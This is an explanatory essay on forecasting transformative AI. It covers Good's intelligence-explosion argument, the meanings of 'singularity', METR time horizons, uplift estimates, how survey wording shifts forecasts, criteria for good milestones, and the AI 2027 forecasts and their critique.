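# Milestones on the path to transformative AI and critiques of the singularity

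## Transformative AI, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters often describe the path to it as a series of milestones, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers, then its researchers, then the best experts in every field. Many of them expect the later milestones to come soon after the earlier ones, because by then AI would be doing much of the work of improving AI. This feedback is usually called an intelligence explosion, and the singularity is futurists' name for the turning point it would cause. The idea dates from the 1960s, and economists, philosophers and other forecasters have raised objections to it.

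### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in a few sentences. Taken apart, it has five steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any human, and it can design a machine better than itself.
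4. The new machine is a better designer still, so it can design a better one, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 has a small gap, since a machine could beat every human at design and still be unable to design a better machine than itself. The step is still fairly easy to accept, because humans designed the first machine, and a much better designer should be able to design a better one.

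Step 5 is harder to accept. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason in the passage. Suppose the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some scale of ability, the third is 5 points better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better successor, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Progress also slows down if the gains stay the same size but each generation takes twice as long to design as the last. Steps 1 to 4 can therefore all be true without an explosion. An explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the search for the next by more than the remaining problems slow it down, and that does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

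Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review systems designed to improve themselves and find that most level off quickly. In one method, Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while above that level the process could become explosive. However, their evidence comes from models working largely alone. An AI company also supplies its models with experiments, new chips and outside checks on what worked, and a loop that includes these might behave quite differently.

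### Three meanings of "singularity"

People use "singularity" for at least three different things, and an objection to one of them can leave the other two standing.

The word "singularity" sometimes means Good's feedback loop or its result. Zhang and colleagues distinguish more carefully between recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state. Recursive self-improvement covers AI's contribution to developing its own successors, which can range from partial help to full autonomy.

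The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Vinge reasoned that once minds greater than ours drive events, our experience of a world run by humans is no longer a guide to what will happen. Science-fiction writers, who try to imagine the future in detail, had already run into what Vinge called "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge was not the first to use the word, and he quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam's memory of a conversation with von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considers superhuman intelligence the essential part.

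Vinge expected a runaway much like Good's, but his limit on prediction doesn't depend on one, because a single jump to superhuman minds would be enough. He listed ways to make that jump other than AI research, including computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biology. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which didn't happen. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

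In mathematics, a singularity of this kind occurs when a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose something takes a year to double, then six months to double again, then three months, and so on. The periods add up to two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The simplest formula with this behaviour is x = 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which x becomes infinite. As t approaches T, T − t approaches zero and x grows without limit. By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time, so it gets very large but is finite on every date.

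No real stock of machines or knowledge becomes infinite. A growth model in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date T omits some limit, such as the supply of energy, that would constrain growth before T. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite. If AI research ran ten times faster for three years and then levelled off, the world might still be unrecognisable.

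### What counts as transformative

"Singularity" has too many meanings, and "superintelligence" describes a mind but not its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky wanted a term for the size of that effect because he needed to decide how much weight AI deserved relative to other causes. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he roughly defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution."

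That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
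- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The difference between the two definitions matters for forecasting. The rough definition concerns AI's effects on the world, so nobody could apply it with confidence until the change was well under way. Most of the detailed definition concerns what AI can do, which someone could in principle check earlier. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other.

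Transformative AI is also a looser idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that was brilliant at a few important sciences and poor at everything else could still be transformative, but its effects would have to be very large. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* stresses that the term means something far larger than the "transformative technologies" or "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes finer distinctions between several levels of social change, some well short of an industrial revolution.

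### What goes into AI progress

Good's machine designs a better successor by thinking alone, but AI companies need other inputs as well to build better systems. The case for or against an intelligence explosion depends heavily on what those inputs are.

A company trains a model on a very large number of chips, adjusting it until it does well on the data, which may be text that people wrote or problems with answers that a computer can check. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Researchers also look for ways to get a better model out of the same chips, and testing their ideas takes compute too. The four main inputs are therefore researchers' labour, compute for experiments, compute for training, and data.

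Researchers often test ideas in experiments much smaller than the final training run and extrapolate from the results. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on just eight chips for a few days. Even so, he treats labour and experiment compute as complementary, meaning that each is more valuable when there is more of the other. Millions of automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner says limited compute is probably the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

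Forecasters often use effective compute to measure gains from better algorithms and more chips in the same unit. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company uses four times as much training compute and its algorithms get three times as much out of each calculation, its effective compute rises twelvefold. The measure does not count data separately, which is a weakness if good data runs short.

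AI that does research adds directly to only one of the four inputs, labour. It can help with the others indirectly, for example by finding efficiencies that let the same chips run more experiments.

### Time horizon, capabilities index and uplift

Two of the usual yardsticks measure what models can do, and the third measures how much they help the people who build them.

**Time horizon** is a measure of AI ability developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and gives models the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer, and the horizon is the task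 length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. A model with an eight-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks that take humans eight hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives an early version of GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about a working week, and that this was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

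The exact figures deserve less trust than the trend. The 320-minute estimate had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, estimating the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

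A week-long time horizon on software tasks also doesn't mean that a model can take over a week of a research manager's job. METR's November update gave models some tasks that call for judgment, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

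**The Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a wider range of tests. It combines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Its statistical method estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together, so two models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Newer versions of both models now lead the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the newer models tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

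Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI justifies reading a steady rise in the index as steady progress, because a one-point gain, unlike a rise of one degree Celsius, may not represent the same amount of change everywhere on the scale. Forecasters who say that progress on such an index has doubled in speed are assuming that each point represents roughly the same amount of improvement.

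**Uplift** is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. An uplift of 4 means a researcher does four days' work in one. The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask the people using AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that the company's best model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the poll, adds that the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

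A company whose researchers work four times faster doesn't make progress four times faster, because labour is only one of the inputs. The resulting speedup in overall progress, called the acceleration, is smaller than the uplift in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how large the gap might be. If effective compute is to grow twice as fast as before while training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Cotra estimates that algorithms would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. This range follows if they previously supplied between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

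Cotra then estimates how much labour it takes to speed up algorithmic discovery, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. The pace of discovery then follows the square root of labour when the compute for experiments is fixed, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra concludes that an acceleration of 2 needs an uplift of roughly 4 to 9 at the start, and more later as the easy discoveries run out. The equal weighting is a simplification, and the uplift has to be larger if experiments matter more than labour.

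Good went from the first ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Forecasters who can measure abilities, uplift and acceleration separately may be able to break that step into stages and argue about each one. They then have to decide how to divide the path to transformative AI into milestones, and whether reaching one milestone makes the next follow quickly.

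## What makes a good milestone

Some milestones aren't much help in judging how close transformative AI is, even though people can define them in advance and forecast their dates. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 without putting lawyers out of work. A doubling of the world economy within a year would matter far more, but by the time it appeared in the statistics, it would be too late to prepare for.

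### Four kinds of milestone

Many milestones are levels of ability. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) grades AI by comparing it with people. "Emerging" AI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent" AI matches the median skilled adult, "expert" AI the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" AI the 99th, while "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman while a general chatbot is only emerging. OpenAI's five levels, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, rank the kind of work AI can do instead of its quality, from chatbots through "reasoners", "agents" and "innovators" to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats general intelligence and superintelligence as regions on a continuum, with no precise line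 between them.

Other milestones concern the replacement of workers. One is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Replacing a worker is harder than matching them on a list of tasks, because workers also notice when their instructions make no sense and remember what the client wanted last month.

A third approach is to define milestones by how fast AI is improving rather than by what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

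Finally, some milestones measure economic effect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known one in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and world output has lately grown by about 3%. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), the "extreme" scenario has GDP growing by 15% a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. At that rate output takes five years to double, which is still slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

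Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, chose a different pair of milestones in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. His median estimate for the interval was about three years. Despite the economic weighting, these milestones measure what AI is able to do, and companies may take years to adopt AI that is already good enough. Christiano's test measures what happens to the economy.

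### What to ask of a milestone

In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman proposed that a milestone for how near AI is to having a large effect on the world should be clear, indicate real effects on the economy and society, measure the thing of interest directly, and be hard to reach by a fluke. These are good requirements, but someone who has to act on a milestone needs a few more.

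Two judges who look at the same evidence should agree on whether a milestone has been reached. "Superintelligence" does badly on this test. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the word for AI that surpasses people in virtually all domains, while Genewein and colleagues use it for, roughly, AI more capable than large organisations of people. If a system beat every individual engineer but couldn't design an airliner as well as Boeing's thousands of engineers working together, a judge using the first definition might call it superintelligent and a judge using the second would not, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

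The judges must also be able to see the evidence at the time. AI companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so a company could reach a milestone internally without disclosing it. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports Ajeya Cotra's proposal that companies publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Cotra also wants to know what share of a company's code changes AI both writes and reviews, with little human involvement in either step. That would be a much better sign of automated research than the share of code AI writes, but outsiders can't see it unless the company discloses it.

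A milestone should also matter, either because it causes something important or because it is a reliable sign of it. Newman's example of a poor sign is the bar exam. It worked as a proxy for legal ability only because the candidates were human, and people who pass tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, such as remembering a case from one week to the next. GPT-4 passed without a reliable memory or a firm grip on facts.

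In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest asking experts which milestones lie on the way to some major development in AI, and which of those would help bring about others. The answers form a diagram with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it makes easier. They call a milestone with many outgoing arrows a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of gas, because reaching it could set off progress in many places at once. One candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store information in a form that a system can reuse and update.

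The weakness of this method is that the arrows are guesses. In 2023 Newman listed four abilities that AI lacked: exploratory work, long-term memory, creative insight and robust reasoning. Newman thought that producing new theorems would probably take progress on all of them, especially insight. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has since produced new mathematics, including a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This could mean that AI now has creative insight, or that mathematics needed less of it than people assumed. The milestone alone can't settle which is true, and we would expect quite different things of AI at, say, running a laboratory depending on the answer.

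Conditional forecasts at least show how strongly people think a milestone is linked to a later outcome. In the pilot study, forecasters' estimate of the chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. They evidently thought such AI would make this acceleration more likely, but still not the most likely outcome.

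An important milestone can still come too late to serve as a useful warning. Newman points out that job displacement in a given occupation will often lag behind what AI can do, because regulation and ordinary friction delay its use. Economic output lags even further. But earlier milestones usually depend on more assumptions about what will follow, so the warnings they provide tend to be less reliable.

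A milestone can also become less informative once people start aiming at it. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a famous test, or the answers can leak into its training data, and the score then rises faster than the ability the test was supposed to measure. A stunt can also technically meet a milestone. A program called Racter "wrote" a published book in 1984, but people were interested in its strings of odd sentences only because a computer had produced them.

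Real work is harder to game, but Newman found that when people use AI to do it, the tasks left to measure are the ones AI can't do. Suppose the milestone is that AI can resolve half of the open requests for improvements on public software projects, and a new model can handle 300 of the 1,000 open requests. Once people use the model to clear those 300, it can't handle any of the remaining 700, so its measured success rate falls to zero. A better model clears another 200 and the same thing happens. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". Counting the share of completed requests that AI resolved avoids this problem, but it measures how people have used all the available tools so far, so it can't test a new model.

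Newman thought only two milestones on the list passed every test: acing the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam now looks like a doubtful choice because it is a timed exam with well-defined problems, much like the proxies Newman warned against. AI that can prove new theorems may still be unable to manage an office. The laundry milestone has held up better, since every house is different and somebody can check whether the clothes are clean.

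Last, a milestone's date shouldn't depend heavily on an arbitrary threshold. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI does text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88–97% of the time by 2030. Because there is no sudden jump, the milestone "AI can do routine office tasks" could be dated to 2024 if a 60% success rate is enough, or perhaps to around 2030 if the threshold is 90% or more.

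Price is another hidden threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI may therefore be able to do a task a decade before anyone would pay for it.

The success rate a milestone requires matters less when progress is fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began in April 2026. Participants estimated when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Recent models already have a 50% time horizon of a week, meaning they succeed at half of the tasks that take people that long. The 80% horizon was an hour and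 a half when the survey began. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon recently has, it will reach eight hours in about nine months. At that pace, requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the milestone by months, and all three groups' estimates were much too late.

### The survey that got two dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, provides the clearest example of a forecast date that depends on wording. It has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest survey had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey, which was larger and asked nearly the same questions, shows the effect of wording well.

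For that edition, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778, about 15%, replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders. Most importantly, it randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions. If two large random groups give very different answers, the difference between the versions is almost certainly the cause.

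Some respondents estimated when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when there would be "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation. A second random split determined whether people gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, or the number of years until its arrival reached a fixed probability.

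*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable by 2116. The second date is 69 years after the first, but it should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, occupations should all become automatable first, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

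The need for companies to deploy AI can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives that need as its reason for treating the later date as the harder milestone, since full automation requires companies to deploy AI as well as developers to build it. One guess about the gap is that the word "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a teacher and everything that could go wrong. Another is that full automation seemed further off to the respondents who answered about occupations because they had just considered several specific jobs one by one.

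Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer, which attracted a lot of attention. The date for occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Both changes are smaller than the difference that question wording makes within a single edition.

AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers to the two questions and estimates that researchers give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, which discusses the same analysis, finds that people have reported the answer about tasks far more widely than the answer about occupations. The range is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, though it averages inconsistent answers without resolving the inconsistency. The change in answers to one fixed question is probably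 more informative than any of the dates, because the wording affects the answers in the same way in every edition of the survey.

### Why benchmark scores fail even when they are accurate

Benchmarks avoid this vagueness, which is one reason forecasters like them. OpenAI's GDPval is among the most realistic. Hundreds of experts helped prepare its tasks, which come from a wide range of real jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts shortly after the benchmark came out. Yet AI's effects on the economy were still muted when Epoch published the piece that February.

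GDPval measures a real improvement, since models now do well on tasks they once did badly, but this doesn't show that AI can do the jobs those tasks come from. A benchmark needs tasks that testers can set and mark repeatedly, so it favours work with clear instructions and a definite end. Suppose a project has 20 steps that all have to be right, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the model completes the project only 36% of the time.

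AI ability is also very uneven across tasks. Epoch's writer had AI agents attempt some of his own work, including moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website, which takes him about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text, and another copied it but made up the footnotes. Epoch cites METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than on METR's main set of tasks, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes. Newer models are far better than the ones he tested, but a single score would hide the same kind of gap in them.

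Automating part of a job also changes the rest of it. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions than they do, they would focus on following up the guest's answers, and the quality of those follow-ups would then limit the quality of the interview. Someone who had defined the job as writing questions would have forecast its automation too early. The writer expected AI to manage all three of the tasks he tried by about early 2029, but expected to keep his job for some years after that.

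### Three milestones compared

The table scores a benchmark milestone, AGI and a doubling of world output against all six requirements.

| Requirement | AI matches experts on GDPval | AGI | World output doubles in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges would agree | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Visible when it happens | Yes, if the developer publishes | Doubtful | Only afterwards |
| Causes or signals something that matters | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
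| Early enough to act on | Yes | Depends on the definition | No |
| Survives being a target | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Date doesn't hinge on a threshold | Mostly | No | Depends on the path of growth |

GDPval's pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, but models improved on the benchmark so quickly that a stricter mark would probably have delayed the milestone by only months. The bigger problem is that AI reached the milestone and little changed afterward.

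AGI has nearly the opposite faults. Reaching AGI would matter enormously, and there is no fixed test that developers can train a model to pass. But they can choose a definition that their latest model meets. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may still agree about what models can do.

A doubling of output in a single year looks the most objective of the three, though statisticians would struggle to measure it if thousands of new products appeared and prices collapsed that year. Output could also double in a rebound from a catastrophe. If growth exploded, it might rise from 50% to 100% within a year or two, so the exact threshold would matter little. But if growth levelled off at 30% a year, output would double every two years and eight months, which would transform the world without ever reaching the milestone.

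Forecasters can work around some of these faults by using several milestones in a row. An early milestone that outsiders can check gives forecasters a reason to revise their dates for later, more important ones. The size of the revision should depend on the link between the early milestone and the later ones, which nobody can observe in advance.

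## From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027, along with quantitative forecasts that link a series of milestones. The group has since replaced its models, redefined its milestones and moved its dates later, then earlier again. Outsiders can follow these changes closely because the group publishes its definitions and most of its model inputs.

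### The 2025 milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divided the last stretch before superintelligence with four milestones:

- A superhuman coder (SC) can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster. The company can also run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using only 5% of its compute.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
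- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the company's median one.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses the best human professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

"Twice as far" means twice as many doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a SIAR's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings).

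Coding comes first because it is easier to train for. There is plenty of code to learn from, and a computer can often check whether a program works, whereas it may take months to learn whether an experiment was the right choice. Kokotajlo and Lifland still gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), or very close to one, because people have often guessed wrong about which skills would be hard for AI.

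### Human years divided by a speedup

To estimate the time between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company that had reached the earlier one but banned AI from its research and got no more compute. They estimated how many years its human researchers would need to reach the later milestone, then divided by the factor by which AI would speed up software research. The dates below assume that the SC arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario.

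| Milestone | Speedup of software research on arrival | Years humans alone would need to reach the next | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 (or 0, with a 15% chance) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The step from SAR to SIAR is an example of the method. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that, at the 2025 pace, it takes about 10 years of research to build AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to build a SAR, which matches the best one. That second step multiplies total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They also assumed that multiplying total research by a given factor always multiplies AI's research ability by a fixed factor. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice the gap from the median researcher to SAR, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times. That makes 15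 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than the company has done when it reaches SAR.

If research ran 25 times faster throughout, 19 years of human work would take about nine months. At 250 times faster, it would take four weeks. The speedup rises from 25 to 250 along the way. If it rises by the same percentage for each year of human work completed, crossing the gap would take about three and a half months, which agrees with the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulation.

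Changing one guess slightly makes a big difference here. If going from the median researcher to the best takes 10 years of research instead of 5, total research doubles in that step, from 10 years to 20. It then has to double twice more, to 80, so humans alone would need 60 years to reach a SIAR instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this gap ran from 2.3 years to 380, and for the gap from SIAR to ASI it ran from 2.4 years to a million. Because these gaps are so uncertain, their interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, even though the median time from SC to ASI was about a year.

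The speedups are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an SC would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. They got the 5 by multiplying guesses about separate benefits, such as running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste compute. When they did the same for a SAR, they got 417. They thought that was too high and used 25 instead, which was close to two estimates based partly on surveys of AI researchers. Some of those surveys had only five to eight respondents. It's reasonable to reject 417, but that makes it hard to trust the 5 much, since it came from the same method.

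### A curve that reaches infinity

The takeoff calculation takes the arrival of the SC as given. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when the SC will arrive. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, doubles it every four and a half months, and finds when it reaches the length an SC would need. The forecasters' estimates of that length differed widely, with a median of ten years for Lifland and a month and a half for Jurkovic.

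Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that an AI able to do a one-month project needs few extra skills to do a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may be harder.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and worked out what the 10% rule implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore reaches a mathematical singularity, becoming infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value, and so passes any length that an SC might need. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15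 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

Titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a few years, but found little support in the data for trusting this one over that period. METR's trend had only 11 data points. Two curves with three parameters each fitted them about equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was only 3–30%.

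Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of engineering tasks from AI research. It then adds time for abilities that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as working in very large codebases or without clear feedback. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code never used it. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those ranges, though Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's range.

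Lifland agreed to drop one of the arguments for superexponential growth, and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's results. The forecasters rejected most of the other criticisms in a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and denied that the mistakes made the model "bad". They defended publishing it partly by arguing that any forecast of this kind needs intuitive estimates, and that a model at least lets critics see them.

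There is a decent argument for some form of superexponential growth. Suppose a time horizon of one year means that a company should give AI the tasks that take less than a year and hire people for longer ones. AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a fixed doubling time never reaches. If such AI is possible, the trend has to steepen at some point. But the argument doesn't show that the steepening starts at 15 minutes, or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Those two assumptions strongly influenced the forecast dates, and titotal was right that they had little justification.

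### What the December 2025 model changed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the timelines and takeoff models with a single one, and the median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes the five years roughly as follows:

- Two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before the SC arrives.
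- One year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff.
- One year came from counting compute for experiments as an input to research.
- One year came from new estimates of the other inputs, mostly those for the time-horizon trend.

Part of the two-year change came from correcting a mistake. Software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a one-off doubling of research effort gives a boost that fades. The group hadn't noticed that its 2025 model ignored this and assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research effort, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the SC.

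Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling and had little to do with AI itself. A reader who had treated the April 2025 dates as a summary of the evidence would have been wrong by several years.

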